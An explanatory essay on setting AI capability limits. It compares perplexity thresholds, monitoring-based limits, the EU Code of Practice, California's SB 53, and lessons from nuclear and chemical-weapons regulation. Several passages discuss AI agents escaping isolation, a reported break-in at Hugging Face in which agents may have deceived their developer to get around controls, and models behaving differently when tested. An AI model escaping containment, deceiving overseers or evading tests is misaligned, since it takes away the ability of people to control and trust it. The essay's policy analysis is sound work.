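Pachocki lists most of the difficulties himself. Developers test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a 12-byte line of text, and the negative logarithms sum to 2.4 for each. If one model splits the line into three tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other splits it into four, its log-perplexity is 0.6, so it looks much better even though both models predicted the line equally well.

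Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this. Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested this measure when he published a score for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could use OpenAI's scale directly because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same method of dividing text into tokens. It reported 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. So companies can compare their models, though Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case.

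The test data are harder to share. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models much. An independent body could keep a secret test set, but somebody would have to create that body and give it access to every developer's models.

A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure the capability a model gains after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length before answering makes it far more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and other later training. OpenAI could have released every model from that period except the larger GPT-4.5 without reaching a limit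 set slightly below GPT-4's score. A strict limit might even push developers to put more effort into the methods that perplexity doesn't measure.

The figures may need correcting. OpenAI changed how it divided text during the period, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the measurement partly explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

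OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This is sensible, but someone has to choose those evaluations, which brings back much of the difficulty a general measure was supposed to avoid. Tests of hacking or biology start from named threats, and a test of general reasoning also misses some capabilities.

It is also unclear how much a given improvement means. The loss has two parts:

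loss = H + D

H is the floor, the part of the data that no model could predict, and D is the model's remaining error. Nobody knows H. If it is 0.6, a fall in H + D from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts D from 0.16 to 0.10, or by more than a third. If it is 0.3, the same fall cuts D by 13%. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that as models approach the floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger leaps.

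### Where to draw the line

Neither Pachocki nor the Altman and Brockman essay says where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks that keeping AI under control requires a cap on the rate of progress, but he knows no good way to set or enforce one.

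Some of this difficulty arises because the proposal is early and vague, and Altman himself says the details will matter a lot. But some of it comes from the approach itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. That is an equally strong reason to doubt a list of named threats and to doubt that anyone can pick the right number. A developer with no attack in mind has no basis for deriving a threshold, whereas Google DeepMind can derive one from the steps of an attack.

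The best reply is to base the limit on monitoring instead of harm. Developers would not go beyond the capability level at which people can still reliably see what models are doing, and would move the limit as monitoring improved. They wouldn't need to know what lies beyond it. This would explain OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer in areas where nobody has written a threat model.

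Testing the monitor still requires named threats, because testers need examples of behaviour it should catch, such as stealing data or sabotaging an experiment. OpenAI's idea of training an adversarial agent widens the range of examples, but a pass still shows only that the monitor works against the kinds of misbehaviour that came up in testing. These threat models are much looser than Meta's scenarios. They describe what a model might do inside a company's systems and leave out the eventual catastrophe.

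### Models that turn out to be harmless

A limit on general capability also holds back models that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten models would cross the limit and two of them are dangerous, one because of a threat on the developer's list and the other because of a threat that isn't on it. If the developer defends only against listed threats, it stops one dangerous model and misses the other. The general limit stops both, but it also stops the eight harmless models and prevents any contributions they would have made to medicine or science.

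Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the missed model would be and how long the harmless ones are delayed. Delaying eight useful products by three months would be a small loss if it prevented a catastrophe, but delaying them until someone invents a new kind of monitor could be a very large one. Amodei's fixed waiting period has the advantage that everyone knows the length of the delay in advance. It also lets people use the new model for other work in the meantime, so most of the benefits aren't delayed. But after 90 days the developer may proceed without having shown anything, unless the agency steps in.

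Some critics find even the open-ended version too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. With a ban, no one would have to decide when monitoring is good enough, but someone would still have to decide which models count as too powerful.

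## European and Californian rules combine a list with a wider duty

The European Union and California already have rules on which dangers a developer must look for, though nobody has yet adopted the industry-wide limits that OpenAI and Amodei proposed in November. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must assess four named risks and search for others. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but only for risks that fit the law's definition of "catastrophic". Both laws use training compute to identify the models they cover.

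The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in another way. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

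### How the European process works

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Measure 2.1 of the Code puts four such risks on every signatory's list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to obtain.
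- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

A developer can't remove any of these by arguing that it sees no causal pathway to severe harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the Code listed manipulation. The reference to decision-makers is useful because it could cover the staff who decide whether to release a model.

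Measure 2.1 also contains the wider duty. The developer compiles a list of risks that could come from its model, under the headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on examples such as major accidents, economic security, concentration of power and animal welfare. It must also consider past incidents, near misses, and warnings from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic, taking into account their speed, irreversibility and potential to set off other risks.

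The developer then applies the same steps to every risk it identifies, including the four named ones. Some steps can overlap, and the developer may have to repeat them.

| Measure | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Writes scenarios in which the risk might materialise |
| 3.1 | Gathers information from outside the model, such as incident data, forecasts and expert interviews |
| 3.2 | Tests the model, partly with open-ended tests |
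| 3.3 | Models the risk, building on the scenarios |
| 3.4 | Estimates the probability and severity of harm |
| 3.5 | Monitors the model after release |
| 4.1 | Decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| 4.2 | Proceeds only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise adds safeguards or restricts the model, and assesses it again |

The European Commission's glossary defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and notes that people often call this threat modelling. So the Code requires a threat model, but only after the developer has identified the risk.

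### A risk that has no scenario yet

Suppose a developer sells AI agents that manage companies' money. Its monitoring shows that several hundred of them made the same bad trade within a few minutes. The losses were small, and nobody at the company can explain how this behaviour would cause a financial crisis.

Under Measure 2.1, the developer can list this as a possible risk to economic security. It then asks whether the behaviour depends on advanced capabilities, whether it could significantly affect the EU market, and whether it could spread at scale. If so, the risk is systemic, and the developer must write scenarios, run tests, model how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate that harm. The developer must also define what would make the risk acceptable, and the risk can delay a release only after that.

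Under the Code, a developer that identifies a risk must then look for the causal pathway to harm. OpenAI's framework reverses this order and requires a causal pathway before OpenAI tracks a capability. The Code's approach seems a better response to ignorance, because a developer that lacks a threat model still has to work on finding one.

The Code is also less strict about measurement. A developer normally defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For risks other than the four that the Code names, the developer can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code's process can therefore still cover a danger that is hard to test for, whereas OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable would exclude it.

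However, a developer can still drop the trading risk early by deciding that it isn't systemic. The AI Act's definition covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and a developer with no scenario might honestly conclude that a crisis isn't foreseeable. The definition also covers significant impacts that result from a model's reach, so the risk could also count as systemic on that basis. One of the Code's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't fully settle, but a recital only guides how people interpret the measures.

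The safety margin offers some protection against scenarios that the developer missed. Suppose a developer accepts a risk only if the chance of severe harm is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Its scenarios imply a chance of 1 in 2,000, but it thinks the true figure could be five times as high because its analysis is incomplete:

5 × 0.0005 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

With that margin, the developer can't release the model. The margin resembles Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted scenarios. The Code requires it to be appropriate for the risk and to account for possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. But the Code doesn't say how large the margin must be, and a developer that could justify a factor of 1.5 would get 1 in 1,333 and could release the model.

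In one case, the lack of a new scenario helps a developer skip independent outside evaluations. The developer can do so if a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one, meaning that it scores no higher on simple benchmarks, has no known difference that would materially increase the risk, and raises no materially different scenario that the developer can reasonably foresee. This avoids needless repetition for minor updates, but it could also exempt a model with a new ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

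The AI Office can check some of this reasoning. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must normally give the Office a report explaining how it identified risks and why it considers them acceptable. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve the model before release.

### California's list of events

SB 53 has a narrower definition of the risks that matter. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

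- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but its single-incident requirement excludes many harms. If a model helps 10,000 fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the threshold. The definition also leaves out a campaign of manipulation that gradually undermines an election.

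The part about evading control is much broader. It covers anything the model does after it escapes, as long as the resulting harm is large enough. Like Meta's treatment of loss of control, it names a failed safeguard without specifying the disaster that could follow.

A risk must still be foreseeable, and SB 53 doesn't define that word. A court might require only that a general kind of harm was foreseeable, such as an escaped model damaging other companies' computers, which would leave room for dangers that people understand only in outline. It might instead expect something closer to a detailed threat scenario, which would turn the law into a strict named-threat requirement. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could help settle this if the case depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

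For risks that meet the definition, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and internal use of its models. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, which are harder to violate than precise ones. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

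SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a large developer must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. But the law has no equivalent process for updating its own list of catastrophic events. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its assignment doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

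### Long-range autonomy under both regimes

Consider again the model that can work unsupervised for weeks, an ability for which OpenAI's framework has no threshold.

The EU Code lists operating autonomously and long-horizon planning among the possible sources of systemic risk. A source isn't a risk, so the ability to work for weeks wouldn't automatically trigger safeguards. But every developer's list of risks includes loss of control, and the developer has to consider how autonomy might contribute to it. The same ability could also add to the risk of cyberattacks, or to a new risk that the developer identifies.

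METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how this might work. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and drew mainly on the Code. One of its loss-of-control tiers begins when a model can succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of AI researchers. Before using such a model internally, the developer would limit its opportunities to sabotage important work, test whether it could get around those limits, and write a safety case. METR cautions that these safeguards might not be enough and that the Code doesn't prescribe them.

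In California, the developer would ask whether the model's autonomy creates a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed events. An unsupervised cyberattack is the obvious candidate. If the developer concludes that such an attack could cause $1 billion in damage, its framework has to explain how the developer handles the risk. SB 53 doesn't require a threshold for autonomy if the developer finds the risk immaterial.

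| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer consider autonomy? | Yes, as a possible source of systemic risk | Only if it could lead to a listed event |
| Must it write a scenario? | Yes, for loss of control and any other systemic risk it identifies | No, but a scenario would help establish that a risk is foreseeable |
| Who chooses the threshold? | The developer, with at least one tier the model has not reached | The developer |
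| Can the assessment stop a release? | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Only if the developer's own framework would stop it |
| What happens before release? | Lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market | A summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

The Code requires more for most purposes, but California more closely oversees models that a company uses only internally. California requires quarterly summaries whether or not the company releases the model. Under the Code, a developer could use a model internally for months before completing the full assessment, although it has to run lighter tests along the way.

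The two regimes would also treat an incident like the Hugging Face break-in differently. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days and defines a reportable incident more narrowly. The break-in caused no deaths or injuries, and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so California would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so there might be a dispute about what OpenAI was testing.

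### What developers had promised in writing

Both regimes rely on developers to find and describe risks, so it matters how well their existing frameworks do this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve frameworks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion for not mentioning the practice, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for addressing it moderately well, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. A firm commitment scored better than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four parts of the assessment and another did the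 fourth. Two more then checked all the scores.

The four parts have equal weight. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34

The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how a company handles unnamed threats. Anthropic ranked first overall mainly because of its governance, while OpenAI scored highest on identifying risks, at 32%.

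All twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new dangers without a particular harm in mind. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but no company clearly committed to looking for new categories of risk. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54% overall, but still no more than 10% on this one.

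Developers did better at modelling risks they had already named. Meta scored 41% because it published concrete threat scenarios, and xAI scored 31%, partly for setting out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. The Code requires signatories to produce estimates of probability and severity for their risk models, but none of the twelve developers published any.

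Meta was searching for new risks despite the near-zero scores. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% on a separate criterion for finding new risks after release, because it holds workshops and periodic threat-modelling exercises, and 75% for its plans to add what it finds to its risk models. These exercises rely on experts to imagine new dangers, whereas open-ended red teaming can reveal something about a model that nobody had imagined.

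Scores for written commitments also have limits. A company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. AI Lab Watch, another assessor, used broader evidence and gave Meta 5% overall, compared with 21% here. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

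The results are somewhat dated because they cover Anthropic's policy before version 3 and Meta's framework before its 2026 revision. The researchers also excluded a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a developer is breaking the EU Code, even though many of the criteria resemble the Code's provisions.

### Searching without a target

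Ordinary red teaming starts with a particular harm. For example, testers might try to make a model give instructions for a dangerous pathogen, and they know what counts as success. In open-ended red teaming, testers have the model, some tools and plenty of time, but no particular harm to look for. They try a wide range of tasks, follow up anything odd, and record abilities or behaviour they didn't expect. Someone then has to decide whether each discovery is a new route to a known harm, a new kind of risk, or just a curiosity.

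Measure 3.2 of the Code requires a version of this. Developers must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing comes after the developer has identified a systemic risk, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of that risk. A developer that gets a surprising result could still return to Measure 2.1 and add a new risk, but it could also follow the wording closely and never test outside its existing list.

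There is little evidence so far that such searches uncover new categories of risk. The closest examples are Meta's exploratory study of Muse Spark and OpenAI's public competition. Most entrants in the competition emphasised a danger that OpenAI already tracked, and they didn't have to show that a model could carry out the misuses they thought up.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find this way. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. The chance that testers see it at least once in n independent sessions is

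1 − 0.999ⁿ

After 500 sessions, the chance is about 39%, and after 3,000 it is about 95%. If testers recognise the danger only half the time they see it, the figure for 3,000 sessions falls to about 78%. A popular model might have millions of sessions a day, so its users would encounter the behaviour long before a small team could confidently rule it out. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would be even harder to catch.

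Open-ended testing is still worth doing, although this is a reason to expect modest results from it. Even a few hundred sessions could reveal a common problem that no threat model covers, and testers can concentrate on new abilities or unusual combinations of tools.

### What the field still doesn't know how to do

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reviewed the remaining difficulties in April 2026. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code, wrote it with colleagues. They sort the problems into three groups: those where experts disagree about the answer, those where established risk management fits AI badly, and those where developers aren't applying what people already know. They put the search for unknown sources of risk in the second group, which suggests that more effort with existing methods won't be enough.

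Older industries have systematic methods for finding dangers. In a hazard and operability study, analysts take each feature of a system and apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways it could depart from its design. Before OpenAI's July evaluation, an analyst could have applied "more" to communication between the agents, which were supposed to be isolated. That would have raised the question of what 1,200 agents might do if they could talk to one another, without the analyst first having to imagine an attack on Hugging Face.

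That example is easy to construct in hindsight. Engineers developed such methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable parts. A general-purpose model has countless uses and can interact with other models in ways that are hard to predict, so an analyst could generate thousands of possible departures and have no good way to choose among them.

Records of past incidents are also of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most harmful ones. Databases also can't include events that have never happened. Published lists of AI risks can help developers notice risks they would otherwise miss, but can also mislead them into thinking the list is complete.

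Some of the gaps are easier to fix. Companies focus on what a model can do and give less attention to its tools, its users and the setting it operates in. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as a failure of implementation. Fixing it for long-range autonomy would mean asking what the model can reach while it works unsupervised, as well as how long it can keep going. The EU Code already lists access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

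The harder problem affects the Code directly, because the Code often requires developers to use methods that are at least "state of the art". That standard will rise as the methods improve. For now, a developer can search carefully for unlisted risks and still miss an important one, and the AI Office has no proven way to tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

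## Nuclear safety and chemical weapons law faced the same choice

Nuclear regulators and the drafters of chemical weapons law also had to work from lists of dangers they couldn't prove complete. Both kept their lists and added protection against dangers that weren't on them. Those additions rely partly on facts about reactors and poisons that don't hold for AI.

### Building a plant for a list of accidents

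The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, defines a design-basis accident as one that a nuclear plant must be designed and built to withstand without losing the systems that protect public health (*Design-basis accident*, NRC glossary). Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012) compares the idea to a building code that requires buildings to survive a magnitude 7.0 earthquake.

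In the 1960s, American nuclear regulators chose a fixed set of malfunctions and accidents for reactor designs to handle, such as a loss of cooling water, and added outside hazards such as earthquakes and floods. For natural hazards, designers consider the worst event on record for the region and add a margin because the records are short and inaccurate.

The list leaves out some accidents that people have described, as well as those nobody has imagined. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for possible accident sequences that designers didn't fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

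### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped from a reactor for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979) explains that a control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators thought the light meant that the valve had closed. Their procedure for a stuck valve contained no warning that they would keep losing coolant unless they shut a second valve.

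Loss of coolant was on the list of design-basis accidents, but the NRC had focused on large breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, noted in his *Supplemental view* that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident.

Engineers had also planned for a tsunami at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The running reactors shut down as intended and the emergency diesel generators started. The first large wave arrived about 40 minutes later. Engineers had designed the plant to withstand waves of 5.7 metres, but the waves that struck were more than 14 metres high, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures reported by TheJournal.ie.

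*Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, a July 2011 report by a task force of NRC staff, describes what followed. Five of the six reactors lost all alternating current, the kind of electricity that runs most of a plant's equipment. Unit 6 kept one air-cooled generator, and operators saved both Unit 5 and Unit 6 by connecting it to Unit 5 as well. Unit 1 lost cooling after several hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 71 hours, and the fuel in each was damaged soon afterwards.

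The plant's owner, TEPCO, had already estimated that a higher tsunami was possible. The IAEA's later report, which International Business Times quotes, found that TEPCO took no interim measures in response and that the regulator didn't require it to act promptly.

So both accidents involved known dangers. At Three Mile Island the regulator had given the danger too little attention, and at Fukushima the plant's defences assumed a wave less than half as high as the real one. OpenAI made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face break-in, because it had described the danger but ranked it too low. These mistakes strengthen the case for protection that doesn't depend on the cause, since such protection can also help when people have named a threat but misjudged its size.

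### Emergency procedures that start from symptoms

Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that before 1979, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which procedure to follow. According to the IAEA, the usual emergency procedures covered the single initiating events that designers had already considered. The procedures therefore had the same gaps as the design and offered little help when several things went wrong at once.

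The main drawback, according to one NRC document, was that the operator had to identify the initiating event correctly at "time zero", from training or experience, before looking up the matching procedure. An operator who guessed wrong could spend the first minutes following instructions for a different accident.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry wrote procedures based on symptoms. If the amount of coolant in a reactor is falling, the cause might be a leak inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor), a leak outside it, or a failure of the normal water supply. Another NRC document includes a proposal to replace the separate procedures for these events with one for low coolant, because the first steps are similar for all three. The operator could then begin restoring the water before identifying the cause.

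In one common format, each step also includes a check. An operator opens a valve to let in cooling water, then looks for evidence that it worked, such as a falling temperature. If the temperature doesn't fall, a second column headed "response not obtained" gives the next thing to try. This might have helped at Three Mile Island, where the crew relied on a light that showed only that a command had been sent, not whether it had worked.

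Symptoms can also mislead operators. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which can lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. The Point Lepreau plant in Canada therefore kept both kinds of procedure, according to *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues. Operators use an event-specific procedure if they recognise the cause and have one for it. A second set of procedures, based on critical safety parameters, covers upsets that the event-specific ones can't handle.

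### Assuming that the power has failed

The 2011 task force criticised the NRC for responding to each new problem by adding requirements without changing the underlying list. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed about 120 actions per plant, and in the 1980s it made a rule about losing alternating-current power. The task force called the result a "patchwork" and concluded that the NRC's approach was incomplete without a strong programme for dealing with the unexpected.

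The NRC ordered changes in March 2012 and made them permanent in its rule *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). Some people wanted the rule to name threats, including cyberattacks on the electricity grid, explosions in nearby gas pipelines and disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. The NRC refused because the range of extreme outside events is "unbounded", so no list could cover it.

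Instead, plants must assume a damaged state without asking what caused it. All alternating current has failed, and the plant has lost normal access to the body of water that carries away its heat. From there, staff must be able to maintain or restore three functions:

- cooling the reactor core
- keeping the containment working
- cooling the pool that holds used fuel

They must be able to do this at every reactor on the site at once, and keep going until the plant can manage without the emergency measures. The industry's answer, FLEX, provides several ways to supply water and power, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains. Plants have portable pumps and generators, and under industry guidance they should also keep a spare set, so a site with two reactors would have enough equipment for three. If the batteries fail as well, staff can run a steam-driven pump by hand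 and read some instruments with portable meters.

The NRC doesn't claim that this covers everything. It says someone can always think of a worse event, such as a meteorite strike, that would defeat the plans.

A more ordinary weakness is that the equipment still depends on the old list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires plants to give the equipment reasonable protection against natural hazards as large as those assumed in the original design. A flood far above that level could disable both the plant and the equipment meant to rescue it.

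Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing all alternating current, and that the backup equipment fails 10% of the time. The chance of losing cooling is then 1 in 10,000. But if a fifth of these power failures come from floods that also destroy the backup, the chance is

0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.00028

or nearly three times as high. The backup is still very useful, but its real value depends on how often one event defeats both layers. The NRC had proposed including newly calculated flood and earthquake levels in the rule. It removed them and dealt with them separately, plant by plant.

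### What the list still does well

The task force wanted to keep the existing design-basis requirements largely unchanged and add to them. It thought the requirements had served the public well and judged an accident like Fukushima's unlikely in the United States.

Fukushima partly supports this view. The plant appears to have responded normally to the earthquake, and the disaster began when the tsunami arrived. A list works well when the event is on it and the designers have estimated its size correctly. That is a good reason to keep the estimates up to date. The task force also recommended re-evaluating earthquake and flood protection every ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Task force reports on US plant safety*.

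Inspectors can also use a list to decide what to check. Safety equipment for design-basis accidents has to meet strict quality standards that don't apply to much of the equipment for other accidents. The NRC task force found that inspectors paid little attention to the industry's voluntary measures because there were no requirements to inspect against. Meta's published scenarios have the same advantage over a general promise to be careful.

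The broader measures required money and staff time, but the NRC didn't give their full cost in the 2019 rule. Its estimate of $7.2 million, or about $110,000 per site, covers only the extra work of moving from the 2012 orders to the permanent rule. Plants had already bought most of the pumps, generators and hoses by then.

Another drawback was weaker assurance that the measures would work. The NRC had proposed making drills compulsory, but dropped the requirement because it didn't expect them to improve safety substantially. The guidance suggests a drill every eight years. One commenter wanted one at least every three years, because skills fade between tests. The NRC also rejected detailed instructions for many tasks, since staff have to adapt to whatever damage they find. That flexibility is the purpose of the rule, but it makes a plant's readiness harder to judge in advance.

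### A ban that covers unlisted chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its drafters knew that chemists would keep inventing poisons, so they defined chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

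The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose. A water company can keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, have treated its use in Syria as use of a chemical weapon.

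Inspectors can't visit every place that holds something poisonous, so the Convention also has three lists, called schedules. They determine what countries must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely check.

| Group | What it contains | Example | Routine controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes |
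| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some peaceful uses, but not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspection above ten times that amount |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year and inspection above 200 tonnes |
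| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most other carbon-based products of large chemical plants | Many ordinary industrial chemicals | Declaration and possible inspection of plants above 200 tonnes a year, with a lower declaration limit for some types |

The last group resembles a general capability trigger. A large plant could switch to making weapons, so inspectors may visit it even if nobody suspects a particular poison. This does not ban the plant's products.

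### How the treaty dealt with Novichok

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent from the Novichok family. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after coming into contact with the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Soviet chemists had developed these agents decades earlier, and one of them had publicly described the programme in the 1990s, but the agents still weren't on the treaty's schedules in 2018. The attack was still unlawful because a toxic chemical intended for killing someone is a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, lawyers might have had to argue about whether the attackers had broken it.

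The missing entry mattered for prevention because countries had no routine duty to declare small amounts of an unlisted nerve agent, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it. The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the Convention took effect. The additions came into force in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

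Two of the new entries cover whole families of related molecules, so a chemist can't evade the list just by slightly changing a known agent. Even so, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny two months later, in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules, though the general purpose criterion still covered it.

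With the criterion, members don't have to predict which poison someone will use, while the schedules give inspectors a manageable set of chemicals to count. To list an agent, members have to publish enough of its chemistry for others to recognise it, which may also help someone make it. Anthropic withheld the details of its weapons threat models for a similar reason.

### Which parts of the nuclear solution fit AI

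An AI developer could fairly easily copy the NRC's starting assumption. Before a test, it could assume that the model has already escaped its isolated environment, without asking how, and check which defences still work. If OpenAI had done this before its July 2026 evaluation, it would have found that nobody was monitoring the agents. The exercise doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. OpenAI's later decision to layer its protections follows similar reasoning.

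The NRC's short list of functions is much harder to copy. A reactor accident can have many causes, but physics limits how it can harm the public, because radioactive material has to get out of the fuel and past the barriers around it. The NRC can protect those barriers by maintaining three functions, so it doesn't need to know whether a flood, a fire or a cyberattack cut the power.

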